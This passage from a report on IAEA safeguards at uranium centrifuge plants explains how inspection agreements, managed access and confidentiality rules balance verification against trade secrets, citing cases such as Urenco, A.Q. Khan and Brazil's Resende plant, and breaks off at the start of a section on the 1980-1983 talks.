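# Protecting trade secrets at inspected uranium enrichment plants, and what it suggests for AI

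## How centrifuge plants work and what inspectors may see

Uranium enrichment is the stage of nuclear fuel production that raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, above the 0.7% that occurs in nature. Most power reactors need uranium that is 3 to 5% uranium-235. Nuclear weapons need a much higher share, and the same equipment can in principle enrich uranium for either purpose. Plants today usually use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. A commercial plant contains thousands of them.

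The firms and governments that own centrifuge technology guard it closely because competitors could copy it and other states could use it to make weapons material. Most of these governments have also promised to let international inspectors check that their plants are used peacefully. An inspector therefore has to find out what a plant produces without learning how its machines work. Companies that develop advanced AI would face a similar problem if governments ever required inspections, and the nuclear arrangements, some more than forty years old, are an obvious precedent to study.

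### From the feed cylinder to the product cylinder

Uranium reaches the plant as uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound of uranium and fluorine. UF6 is a white crystalline solid at room temperature and vaporizes at 56.6°C, according to *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Laughter, McCowan and colleagues, 2012), a guide from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It can therefore travel as a solid in a steel cylinder, and plant staff can turn it into gas by warming the cylinder at a feed station.

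The gas passes from the feed station into a header pipe, a shared pipe that serves one cascade or a group of them. A cascade is a set of centrifuges piped together, because a single machine enriches the gas only slightly. Each step sends somewhat richer gas forward and somewhat poorer gas back. The cascades stand in the cascade hall, the most secret room in the plant.

The enriched stream (the product) and the depleted stream (the tails, or waste) leave the hall through separate header pipes. At withdrawal stations, staff collect each stream in cylinders, which they weigh, sample and store. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for designers and operators, shows a typical layout with two buildings. One holds the feed and withdrawal stations and the centrifuge halls. The other holds product storage and the stations where staff blend batches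 to the enrichment a customer has ordered. Tails may stay on the site for years. Some operators send them away for conversion into a more stable oxide, and some feed them through the cascades again.

Over a year, far more uranium flows through the plant than the process holds at any moment, so the IAEA focuses on receipts and shipments. This suits the operator because inspectors learn little about centrifuges from cylinders and scales, and because the plant runs continuously and would lose money if it stopped for a stocktaking. To carry out the annual inventory without a shutdown, inspectors may watch staff replace the cylinders at the stations with ones the inspectors have already checked, so that the cylinders that were in use can be measured too.

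The industry measures the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and owners state the capacity of a plant in SWU per year. The definition starts from two balances. If F, P and W are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and x stands for the fraction of uranium-235 in each, then

F = P + W

F·x(F) = P·x(P) + W·x(W)

The separative work is

SWU = P·V(x(P)) + W·V(x(W)) − F·V(x(F)), where V(x) = (1 − 2x)·ln[(1 − x)/x]

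The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either one. Making 1 kg of uranium at 4.5% from natural uranium, with tails at 0.25%, takes about 9.2 kg of feed and 6.9 SWU, and leaves 8.2 kg of tails. An operator can use less feed by using more SWU, or less SWU by using more feed.

By convention, low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20% uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20% or more. Most of the separative work needed to turn natural uranium into weapons-grade material is done in the early stages of enrichment, so starting from a stock of LEU leaves much less work to do. Inspectors are therefore interested even in plants that have only ever made reactor fuel.

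### What inspectors have to detect

Safeguards is the collective name for the accounting, inspections and measurements by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectorate in Vienna, checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. For a centrifuge plant, Laughter and colleagues break the task into three goals:

- to detect the diversion of uranium that the operator has declared;
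- to detect undeclared feed, and the surplus LEU that the operator could make from it;
- to detect the production of HEU.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss or undeclared production of a significant quantity of uranium within one month if the material is HEU, and within one year for other kinds. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, 75 kg of uranium-235 in LEU, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium. These amounts and time limits are planning goals, and the standard safeguards agreement contains the words "timely detection" and "significant quantities" but no figures for either.

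At 4.5% enrichment, 75 kg of uranium-235 comes in about 1.7 tonnes of uranium, slightly more than one standard product cylinder holds. An inspector who counts and weighs cylinders has a fair chance of noticing that much missing. The HEU goal is much harder to meet because, even at the 20% threshold, 25 kg of uranium-235 comes in only 125 kg of uranium, less than a tenth of the LEU quantity, and inspectors have a twelfth of the time to detect it.

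Against diversion the main defence is bookkeeping. The IAEA divides a plant into material balance areas, zones for which it can measure everything that enters and leaves and can establish the stock inside. For each zone it calculates the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The result is almost never zero, since every scale and sample has some error and a little uranium always settles in the pipes. Inspectors ask whether measurement error can explain the gap, and whether gaps over several years drift in one direction. They verify the whole stock once a year and usually visit about once a month in between. According to the IAEA, the aim is to have all receipts and shipments available for checking, and to check at least 20% of the flow, chosen at random.

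The declared books still balance if an operator brings in an unrecorded cylinder, enriches its contents and removes the product without recording it. To meet the surplus LEU goal, inspectors therefore check the feed and withdrawal stations for cylinders and connections that should not be there. Undeclared HEU could go unrecorded in the same way, and the IAEA warns that some plants could turn LEU into HEU faster than earlier safeguards planning had assumed.

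Inspectors checking for HEU production can hardly avoid entering the cascade hall. There they confirm that nobody has added a feed or withdrawal point, that no undocumented pipe leaves the area, and that the operator has not rearranged the declared piping. They may also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and measure the enrichment of the gas in a header pipe from outside the pipe. A bargain is possible largely because these checks all concern the plant's plumbing and none requires looking inside a centrifuge.

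How well an operator can separate what inspectors need to see from what it needs to hide depends on the building. An IAEA guide, which has no legal force, sorts activities in the centrifuge hall into those that inspectors carry out, those they may watch and those the operator should conceal. It recommends fixed inspection routes that keep proprietary equipment out of sight and the relevant pipes in view, so that the operator has less to cover. It advises operators to consider curtains and covers only where restricting access to the location cannot adequately protect the secret.

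### The inspectorates and Urenco

The IAEA dates from 1957. Its member states elect a Board of Governors, which sits above the Director General and the inspectors and decides what to do when inspectors report that they cannot verify something. Two regional bodies work alongside the IAEA. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, also dates from 1957, and European Commission inspectors visit civil nuclear plants in the European Union on its behalf. Brazil and Argentina founded the smaller Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991, after years of suspicion about each other's nuclear programmes. It sends inspectors from each country into the other's plants.

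The enrichment company Urenco grew out of a treaty that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed at Almelo in 1970 to develop the centrifuge together. The British and Dutch states each own a third, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE share the remaining third. Urenco enriches uranium at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico. Its ownership complicates inspections because Britain has nuclear weapons while the Netherlands and Germany do not, and the law treats them differently.

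### The clauses that protect the operator

The inspectorate's duty of secrecy is older than the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), the rulebook for inspecting individual plants and shipments, requires the inspectorate to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets (paragraph 13). It also gave inspectors a right of access to large reactors at all times. Inspectors could visit isotope-separation plants too, but the rulebook contained no special procedures for those plants.

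The NPT, which took effect in 1970, obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. This gave industrial states with commercial nuclear ambitions a strong reason to want limits on what inspectors could see. In April 1971, the Board of Governors approved a new standard text for safeguards agreements, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Individual states' agreements largely repeat its paragraphs, five of which matter most to an operator with trade secrets to protect.

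Paragraph 5 requires the IAEA to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The IAEA may not pass on what it learns to any state, organization or person, except to staff who need the information for their duties and to the Board of Governors, in both cases only as far as the work requires. The Board's members are governments, some of which have enrichment industries. The agreement sets no penalty for a leak. Under paragraph 17, claims for damage between the state and the IAEA are settled under international law, and the company that owned the secret is not a party to the agreement.

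Under paragraph 8, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information consistent with its task. This still includes the plant's purpose, nominal capacity and location, the general layout of the important equipment, and the form and flow of the nuclear material (paragraph 43). If the state regards some design information as especially sensitive, it can ask the IAEA to examine it on the state's own premises. The papers then do not go to Vienna, provided that they remain available "for ready further examination". The IAEA suggests to plant designers that the papers could be kept in an on-site store under two seals, one belonging to the state and one to the inspectorate, which would meet both conditions. The clause controls copies but cannot stop inspectors from remembering what they have read.

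The IAEA needs the state's consent before it assigns an inspector (paragraph 9). The state may object to an inspector when the IAEA proposes one or at any later time, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. This lets the state keep out a person with ties to a competitor, or with more centrifuge expertise than it is comfortable with. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board, which provides a political check on abuse. Representatives of the state may also accompany inspectors, as long as they do not delay or obstruct them (paragraph 89).

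Under paragraph 46(b)(iv), the parties may, at the state's request, draw a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors would then measure what crosses the boundary without examining the step inside. For a cascade hall, this is close to an ideal solution against simple diversion. But paragraph 110 requires that it still be possible to determine the stock inside any such area when necessary, so the area cannot be wholly closed to measurement. The arrangement also works only if inspectors know every opening. A hidden pipe or an unrecorded cylinder would defeat it, and inspectors enter the hall to check for these. The clause can therefore reduce what an operator has to show, but inspectors cannot rely on it alone to determine whether anybody is making HEU.

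Under paragraph 76(c), inspectors on routine inspections may enter only the strategic points, which are places in the plant that the state and the IAEA have agreed on beforehand, and may read the accounting and operating records. The agreed list goes into the subsidiary arrangements, a detailed document that accompanies the safeguards agreement. Under the definition in paragraph 116, the points together must yield the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. An operator can use that phrase to argue that measurements at the stations are sufficient and a visit to the hall is not necessary, while an inspector can use it to argue that the information is insufficient without the hall.

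INFCIRC/153 does not mention cascade halls, so whether inspectors could enter them remained in dispute until the talks of 1980–1983. There, the technology holders and the inspectorates agreed to a small number of unannounced visits a year, known as limited-frequency unannounced access. Both sides had some reason to settle. Under paragraph 76(a) of INFCIRC/153, until the strategic points are in place, inspectors making their initial checks may go to any location where the state's first report or their own visits indicate that there is nuclear material.

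### What remains open to inspectors

Other clauses limit how far an operator can use these paragraphs to keep inspectors away. The IAEA may visit a plant to verify the design information the state has supplied (paragraph 48). It may install its own measuring and surveillance equipment where the subsidiary arrangements provide for it (paragraph 75). If it finds a state's information inadequate, it may seek a special inspection, with access beyond the strategic points (paragraphs 73 and 77). The extra access requires the state's agreement, but if the state refuses, the matter can go to the Board or an arbitral tribunal, and the Board can demand immediate action in an urgent case.

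The amount of notice inspectors give matters as much as where they can go, because an operator warned of a visit could use the time to hide evidence. For a plant that enriches uranium to no more than 5%, inspectors must normally give a week's notice of a routine visit. Above 5%, the minimum is 24 hours. However, paragraph 84 allows the IAEA to carry out a portion of its routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. To visit a cascade hall unannounced, inspectors need both this right and an agreed strategic point in the hall.

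Annual inspection time is also capped. At plants that enrich uranium to 5% or less, the maximum is 100 inspector-days plus 0.4 days for every "effective kilogram", a unit that weights uranium by the square of its enrichment. A plant that ships 500 tonnes of uranium a year at 4.5% would, counting only its product, have a little over 1,000 effective kilograms and a cap of roughly 505 inspector-days. That allows frequent visits, so inspectors are constrained more by where they may go and how little notice they may give than by how often they may come.

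Under paragraph 76(d), if a state concludes that unusual circumstances require extended limits on access, it and the IAEA must promptly make arrangements that still let the IAEA carry out its safeguards responsibilities. The Director General must report each arrangement to the Board. A state that limits access risks leaving the IAEA unable to verify that no diversion has taken place, in which case the Board may formally say so and take the matter further (paragraph 19).

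### Managed access under the Additional Protocol

INFCIRC/153 works best for material that a state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities, and in May 1997 the Board approved a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must provide more information and give inspectors more access. Inspectors may go to any place on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or with two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection or a design check. They may look around, take environmental samples and use radiation detectors. However, the IAEA must not "mechanistically or systematically" try to verify the state's declarations, and its access to places on a site has to be selective.

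The old method of protecting secrets was to keep inspectors out of most rooms, but it became much less useful once whole sites were opened to them. Article 7 provides another method, called managed access. If the state requests it, the state and the IAEA must arrange a visit to prevent the spread of proliferation-sensitive information, meet safety or security requirements, or protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. The state may tell the IAEA in advance where it expects to need managed access. The article does not list permitted techniques, but typical ones are covering equipment, logging off computer screens, or leading inspectors along a set path.

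Under the same paragraph of Article 7, managed access may not prevent the IAEA from providing "credible assurance" that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This includes resolving any question about whether the state's declarations are correct and complete. The host may therefore choose, within limits, how inspectors reach an answer, but may not use a cover or a locked door to prevent them from reaching one. Article 7 does not define credible assurance or name anyone to settle disputes. If the two sides disagree over a particular cover, the inspectors' main leverage is that they can withhold a favourable conclusion.

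Under INFCIRC/153, an operator protects secrets mainly by limiting where inspectors go. Under the Additional Protocol, it does so mainly by limiting what they see once they are there, which requires more preparation from the operator and more judgement from the inspectors. The protocol partly compensates with firmer rules on confidentiality. Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain a regime that covers the employment conditions of its staff and the procedure after a suspected breach, and the Board must approve and periodically review that regime. The state also has slightly less control over the choice of inspectors, because anyone the Board has approved counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months.

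Inspectors still make routine visits to strategic points in declared enrichment plants under the older safeguards agreement. The protocol adds further access, which Article 7 governs. A state without a protocol cannot rely on Article 7 when it covers its machines, and it is not bound by the article's proviso.

### Which agreements apply where

The Netherlands and Germany are parties to a single agreement between the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons (INFCIRC/193). The agreement follows INFCIRC/153, and both states have had an Additional Protocol in force since 2004. The IAEA and the European Commission both send inspectors to the two countries' plants at Almelo and Gronau, and a protocol to the agreement sets out how the two inspectorates coordinate.

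As a nuclear-weapon state, the United Kingdom has no duty under the NPT to accept inspection. Under a voluntary offer agreement, it offers civil plants and material, and the IAEA selects which of them to inspect. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, such offers were meant partly to ease the fear that inspection would put the nuclear industries of states without nuclear weapons at a commercial disadvantage. Secrecy was part of that fear, since a German or Dutch firm would otherwise have had to admit inspectors while a British one did not. Britain's present agreement, with its own Additional Protocol, dates from the end of 2020, when Britain left Euratom's safeguards system. A voluntary offer gives weaker assurance. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* shows that, for Britain and the four other nuclear-weapon states,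 the IAEA concluded only that material in selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow.

Brazil's obligations come from a 1991 agreement between Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA (INFCIRC/435). The two countries concluded it before they joined the NPT, and the Board of Governors later approved exchanges of letters confirming that it also meets their obligations under that treaty. It covers all nuclear material in all of Brazil's nuclear activities and follows INFCIRC/153, including its protection of industrial secrets and its limit on routine access. ABACC is a full party, so Brazil has to satisfy two inspectorates. The agreement was also the framework for the dispute that arose when Brazil put its centrifuges at Resende behind panels and the IAEA objected, which came to a head in 2004.

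Brazil had not signed an Additional Protocol as of 2025, so a satisfactory annual result from the IAEA covers only the uranium that Brazil has declared. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, counts 45 countries with a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol in force. For these countries, the IAEA concluded only that declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For states with a protocol, it can conclude that all nuclear material did, though it had reached that finding for only 72 of the 132 in the same count.

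## What enrichers keep secret, and from whom

An operator may hide its centrifuges to protect them from commercial rivals or to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. It may also be hiding something embarrassing or illicit, such as undeclared enrichment, a stolen design, or machines that perform worse than ministers have claimed.

The agreements with the IAEA protect commercial and proliferation-sensitive secrets, but they do not entitle a state to conceal a violation. Inside a plant, it is hard to tell which of these is being hidden, because the same panel can cover any of them. A company protecting a new type of bearing and a company that copied its bearing from someone else would cover the same part of the machine and give inspectors the same explanation. A state can also have more than one motive. If it bought its design from smugglers, it may want to hide the purchase and also sincerely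 fear that others will steal the design.

Inspectors can partly avoid the problem, because they do not need to know why the panel is there if they can still check the pipes and take their measurements with it in place. Motive matters more to the governments on the IAEA's Board, which have to decide how much patience a state deserves when a cover does obstruct inspectors.

### What rivals and weapons programmes could learn

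A trained visitor who sees the outside of a centrifuge can estimate its size, how closely the operator packs the machines, and what equipment each one needs around it. A competitor could infer from this which line of development the company had followed, but could not build the machine, because most of the difficulty lies in the materials, the manufacturing and the parts inside the casing. Drawings, or a long conversation with an engineer, would help a competitor far more than a glimpse.

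Process data can reveal more than the sight of the equipment, because the flow of gas through a cascade and the enrichment at each end show how well the machines perform. A long record might also show how often they fail, which affects a company's costs. Some delegates at Urenco's 2009 conference in Chester feared that detailed process monitoring could expose sensitive information to both competitors and weapons programmes, according to Friend's *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009*, the company's summary of the meeting.

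The number of centrifuges in a plant is sensitive because dividing the plant's declared capacity by it gives the average output of each machine. If a plant has a declared capacity of 1 million SWU a year and a visitor counts 20,000 centrifuges, each delivers about 50 SWU a year. If the visitor counts only 10,000, each delivers about 100, and the owner is well ahead of a competitor whose machines deliver 50. With a guess at what a machine costs to build, the competitor could then estimate the owner's cost per SWU and how low the owner could bid for a contract.

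Inspectors would like to know the same figure. Critics of the inspection rules of the 1980s have pointed out that the IAEA does not verify how much each centrifuge can separate. An operator could therefore understate its plant's capacity and use the excess to make undeclared LEU. Controlling the route inspectors walk through the hall cannot resolve this conflict between secrecy and verification.

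Commercial secrets also lose their value sooner than proliferation secrets. Once a company has a better centrifuge, its old model loses most of its value to competitors. But an old model that works is still valuable to a state with no centrifuges, since that state has no customers to win and can tolerate high costs. A government worried about proliferation therefore has to keep protecting older halls even after a decade or two, when an operator with only commercial worries could relax.

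### Urenco's technology as property and state secret

Urenco's know-how is proprietary, and the governments behind the company also classify it. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) puts Urenco's share of the world enrichment market at nearly 30% at the end of 2012, and cites estimates that the company might be worth about $15 billion. The delegates at Chester, who included staff from the inspectorates, generally agreed that centrifuge technology must remain a state secret. Some also complained that competition was unequal, because around three-quarters of the world's enrichment capacity was in nuclear-weapon states' plants that international inspectors did not visit.

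The ownership of the technology suggests that commercial rivalry is the lesser worry. Urenco transferred its centrifuge know-how to the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which it has owned jointly with its French competitor Areva since 2006. Both firms use ETC's centrifuges to sell enrichment, so neither can gain an advantage over the other by hiding the technology. Yet their plants are in principle "black boxes", whose operators have no access to the technology inside the machines. In practice, ETC has shared a limited amount of classified information with safety regulators and with people who assemble centrifuges for the plants.

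Keeping the centrifuge design secret from a plant's own operator makes little sense as protection against commercial rivals, but it reduces the number of people who could copy a centrifuge. It also offers some protection against misuse by the operator, because the operator could not build more machines for a secret plant. The Chester delegates who favoured the idea accepted that it would limit such misuse but not eliminate it.

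The two interests diverged in 2013, when Urenco's shareholders were preparing to sell. The Dutch government wanted the three founding states to keep powers that would override those of any new owner, including the power to dismiss directors who exposed the company to proliferation risks and the power to strip shareholders of their votes. Other shareholders and potential buyers replied that such terms would make the shares unattractive. Purely commercial secrets would not have caused this problem, because the buyer of a company normally expects to acquire its secrets too.

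### The Khan theft

The Dutch have reason to be cautious. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm contracted to the centrifuge programme, and he took centrifuge know-how home with him. Hibbs and Rengifo trace its later use to secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran. In 2004 Khan admitted supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Agents of Iraq also obtained Urenco technology, but not through Khan.

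As an employee, Khan had advantages that inspectors lack. An employee can spend months among drawings and colleagues, and can go back to whatever he didn't understand the first time. An inspector comes for a short visit, usually with an escort, to look at pipes and cylinders. Khan's case suggests that a government's centrifuge secrets are most likely to escape from its own laboratories and suppliers.

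Khan's theft does not prove that inspectors are harmless, because in the 1970s they had no settled right to enter cascade halls and so had little opportunity to steal what he stole. The theft does show how much damage one insider can do, and that the damage is permanent, since the Netherlands could not recover the design by tightening its security afterwards. That is a reason for care with anybody who sees the machines, including inspectors.

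### The disputed origin of Brazil's centrifuges

Khan's network also made it harder for any new enricher to claim privacy. As Brazil prepared to open its plant at Resende in 2004, it wanted to cover its centrifuges, which the Brazilian navy had designed. It said they used an unusual arrangement of magnetic bearings that gave it a significant commercial advantage. The science minister called the technology "100 percent Brazilian". *Brazil as Litmus Test*, a 2005 analysis by Squassoni and Fite, reports persistent rumours that Brazil was hiding technology it had acquired covertly, possibly a German model of Urenco's or a design from Pakistan. A Pakistani design would probably also have come from Urenco originally, because Khan got his designs there.

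The rumours had some basis in Brazil's history. In 1953 an agent of Brazil's national research council secretly persuaded West German scientists to build several centrifuges. British occupation authorities, working with the United States, blocked the delivery, though some accounts say Brazil obtained a few machines later in the decade. In 1979 Brazil's military government started a secret nuclear programme outside international safeguards, and by 1982 it had enriched uranium on a laboratory scale. Such a programme could have bought foreign help without outsiders learning of it.

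None of this shows that the machines at Resende were copies. The German centrifuges of the 1950s predate Urenco, so they cannot be evidence that Brazil copied a Urenco model. The navy could plausibly have produced its own design between 1979 and 2004. Squassoni and Fite present the suspicion as rumour and cite no drawing, component or witness to support it.

Brazil's commercial argument was not strong either. Critics told the trade press that Urenco had once tried a similar bearing and dropped it as inefficient. If they were right, the idea was neither new nor worth much to Urenco, though a resemblance in one component would not prove theft. Brazil reportedly had no plans to export enriched uranium before 2015, and its secrecy kept outsiders from checking how efficient the machines were. But Brazil hoped to become a nuclear fuel supplier, and a design that Urenco had rejected could still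 have helped a newcomer to the business, or a weapons programme.

So all three motives remain possible. An inspector who knew Urenco's centrifuges might have determined where Brazil's design came from by looking at its machines, but the panels prevented this. The compromise that the IAEA and Brazil apparently reached in late 2004 let Brazil keep the bearings covered in the first part of the plant, without requiring anyone to find out where the design came from.

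### Inspectors without security clearance

Some delegates at the Chester conference doubted whether IAEA staff could be trusted with what they saw. Host countries vet Euratom staff and enrichment company employees and give them security clearances, but IAEA staff have no such clearances. Friend notes that other delegates did not share this concern, and mentions no actual leak. Of the 77 people present, 23 worked at enrichment plants and 13 for inspectorates, so operators' concerns were well represented. Delegates also wanted thorough training for new inspectors, and the inspectorates thought courses at enrichment plants were especially useful. Training that helps inspectors notice misuse also helps them understand any secrets they see.

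Requiring inspectors to hold security clearances would be awkward. The IAEA recruits from many countries, and Brazil and Germany, for example, would have little reason to rely on each other's clearances. If every host vetted every inspector, a state with something to hide could use the process to delay inspections or keep out the most capable people. States can already object to individual inspectors, which partly serves the purpose of vetting. Vetting also doesn't guarantee honesty. A.Q. Khan had a Dutch security clearance when he stole centrifuge designs in the 1970s.

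The IAEA relies on rules of confidentiality instead. The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) contains a good summary of them, in a letter from Iran's ambassador in Vienna that quotes the obligations one by one. Iran accuses the IAEA of breaking them. The IAEA's founding statute forbids the Director General and staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work. Under the staff regulations, this duty continues after they leave. Departing employees must also affirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents.

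In 1997 the Board approved the more detailed regime that the Additional Protocol requires. A state may ask the IAEA to classify a document as confidential, and the IAEA may not declassify it without that state's consent. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the main protections as classification, access only for staff who need the information, and several layers of security controls. The safeguards department keeps its most sensitive data on a network with no connection to the internet, trains its staff in security, and has improved its ability to detect intrusions because attempts have become more frequent and sophisticated. This description includes no record of alleged breaches or the outcomes of investigations, so it doesn't show whether the precautions work.

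### The record of leaks

IAEA reports often leak. In June 2013 someone gave the media the full safeguards report for 2012, which the IAEA normally restricts to member states (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). Iran complained in 2005 that Western media regularly published confidential reports before the Board met to discuss them, and in 2020 its ambassador threatened legal action over another disclosure (Tasnim, *Iran Pledges Legal Action on Leakage of IAEA Confidential Report*, 2020). On 13 November 2026 the IAEA circulated a confidential report on Iran to its members, and the Associated Press quoted from it the same day (*Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

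Many government officials can read an IAEA report once it has been distributed, and some have political reasons to publicize it, so inspectors are not the obvious suspects when one leaks. Iran's ambassador complained in 2021 that more than 1,000 people had access to the website through which the IAEA distributes such documents, including some who had left their countries' missions. Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, protested that news agencies had published one report on Iran five minutes after Board members received it. He nevertheless said he was sure that the IAEA's staff were not to blame, according to Iran News (*Leaked IAEA confidential report on Iran outrageous*).

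At least one leak of this sort involved Urenco's plants. In the 1990s, European legislators passed on a memorandum by the head of the IAEA's safeguards department about his negotiations with Euratom. It described, among other things, the IAEA's difficulties in trying to use new verification techniques at the company's plants. Such a document could embarrass both inspectorates, but it is far less sensitive than a centrifuge drawing.

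Iran has also made more serious accusations. In September 2026 it said that breaches of confidentiality at the IAEA had exposed information that others later used to sabotage safeguarded plants, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). In November the head of its atomic energy organization, Mohammad Eslami, accused the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies, as Prensa Latina reported in *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Al-Ahed News' longer account, *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries*, adds suspicion but no proof. It notes that the Board adopted a resolution against Iran on 12 June 2025, a day before Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, but this timing does not show that the IAEA gave anyone targeting information. Later in November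 2026 an Iranian spokesman repeated the older complaint that reports were released early to Western media, and blamed American and European pressure, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026).

In one of its complaints, Iran's mission in Vienna protested that Grossi's public remarks about the location of Iranian nuclear material were an unauthorized disclosure, as IMNA reported in *Iran Protests Grossi's Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*. The two sides disagree about what the law allows the Director General to say, not about the evidence.

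IAEA staff have also been accused of leaking secrets to an inspected country. MEMRI's *U.S.-Based Saudi Journalist Tweets Iranian Intelligence Ministry Document* (2022) describes what the journalist presented that year as an Iranian intelligence document, which indicated that IAEA employees had passed secrets from the investigation of Iran to Tehran in 2004. A document that surfaced on Twitter is weak evidence by itself. If it is genuine, it would show that IAEA staff can leak, though the secrets came from the IAEA's own investigation and were not a company's technology.

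Nobody making these accusations has identified a centrifuge design or performance figure that an inspector passed to a competitor or a weapons programme. This is mildly reassuring but not conclusive, because the recipient would have every reason to keep quiet, and a company that suspected a loss might not want to publicise it. The record does show that information becomes much harder to protect once it moves from inspectors' files into reports for governments, so operators have good reason to care about what inspectors write down and how much detail they send to the Board.

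Iran also differs from Urenco and Brazil in that it fears attack more than imitation. In 2005 it was already asking the IAEA to bear in mind the threat of armed strikes on its plants. In November 2026, while the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, Iran again stressed confidentiality and said that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack. At the time, the IAEA did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan. Covering a centrifuge would not help a state with this fear, because it wants to hide the plant's location.

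## Limited access agreed for Urenco and the other technology holders, 1980–1983

### The refusal at Almelo

The first dispute over a cascade hall arose at Urenco's plant in Almelo. The safeguards agreement for Euratom's members without nuclear weapons took effect in 1977, and the IAEA had to work out how to inspect a centrifuge plant that was already running. Demetrius Perricos, then an IAEA official, recalled the episode in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States. One of his inspectors, Ken Sanders, had come from the American energy department. When the inspectors asked to enter the plant, their hosts refused.

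The hosts did not mind inspectors working outside, but Perricos objected that checks from outside could not rule out that the operator was diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared. The operator could set aside a few cascades to make HEU from unrecorded feed and still have every cylinder in its place.

Perricos was speaking long afterwards, and some of his dates are inexact. He places his part in the negotiations in 1985, two years after they ended. He probably means putting the agreement into practice, which he took over from a colleague. But the archives confirm that the two sides were stuck. Mark Walker, a researcher at Princeton, studied American, British and German documents from the period and presented his results at a seminar. A summary of the seminar, the Belfer Center's *The Past, Present, and Future Development of International Safeguards*, describes a deadlock in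 the 1970s over how much time inspectors should spend at a plant, where they could go, and whether the IAEA should look for undeclared material and activities at all.

The disagreement about undeclared activities strongly influenced the other two. If the IAEA only had to confirm a state's declarations, it could do most of the work by weighing and sampling material at the feed and withdrawal stations. If it also had to find undeclared enrichment, the cascade hall was the obvious place to look. West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States on this point. Several governments also distrusted American motives. The United States had recently promoted an international review of the nuclear fuel cycle, and they suspected that the review's real purpose was to keep states without nuclear weapons out of enrichment and reprocessing. For a time, it was doubtful whether talks would take place.

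### Six governments and two inspectorates

The talks began in November 1980 under the name Hexapartite Safeguards Project (HSP). "Hexapartite" refers to the six governments that held centrifuge technology: Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia. The IAEA and Euratom also took part. Earlier in 1980, *Views on International Safeguards at Uranium Enrichment Plant*, by Menzel, Boright and Brenner, had explained the American position going into the talks, which was that the IAEA had to be able to inspect enrichment plants effectively without compromising sensitive information. Menzel later led the American delegation.

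The participants assigned one team to study how to verify a plant's material balance and another to study access to the cascades. For the second team, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, examined the options for a plant that the United States was building at Portsmouth, Ohio. They considered 290 combinations of instruments, procedures and objectives, narrowed them to 84 that looked feasible, and offered ten candidate strategies as an example. A small group of employees of the contractor, Union Carbide, made many of the judgements, partly using preliminary calculations, and Gordon and colleagues warned that some of the ten strategies might prove unworkable.

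The paper is more useful on what inspectors could learn inside the cascade hall. Most of the signs of HEU production it lists are ones inspectors still look for, such as added feed points and altered cascades. If the operator was making surplus LEU, inspectors could not tell from the enrichment process, because a cascade works the same way whether or not the LEU is declared. They could catch the surplus production in the hall only if they happened to see the extra cylinders or an alteration to the declared design. Gordon and colleagues also ranked detecting HEU as the most important task, because LEU cannot be used directly in a nuclear explosive.

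They also looked for ways to keep inspectors out of the most sensitive areas. Plant staff could install and service radiation monitors that the IAEA would check remotely, or carry sealed instruments through the hall while the inspector waited outside. Nobody had experience with the first option. The second required a reliable way to tell where the instrument was and whether staff were using it correctly, and the paper called it the most technologically difficult option and possibly impracticable. Both replaced only radiation measurements. An inspector still had to look at the pipes, and no technology in 1981 offered a good way to do this from outside.

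### The quarrel among Urenco's governments

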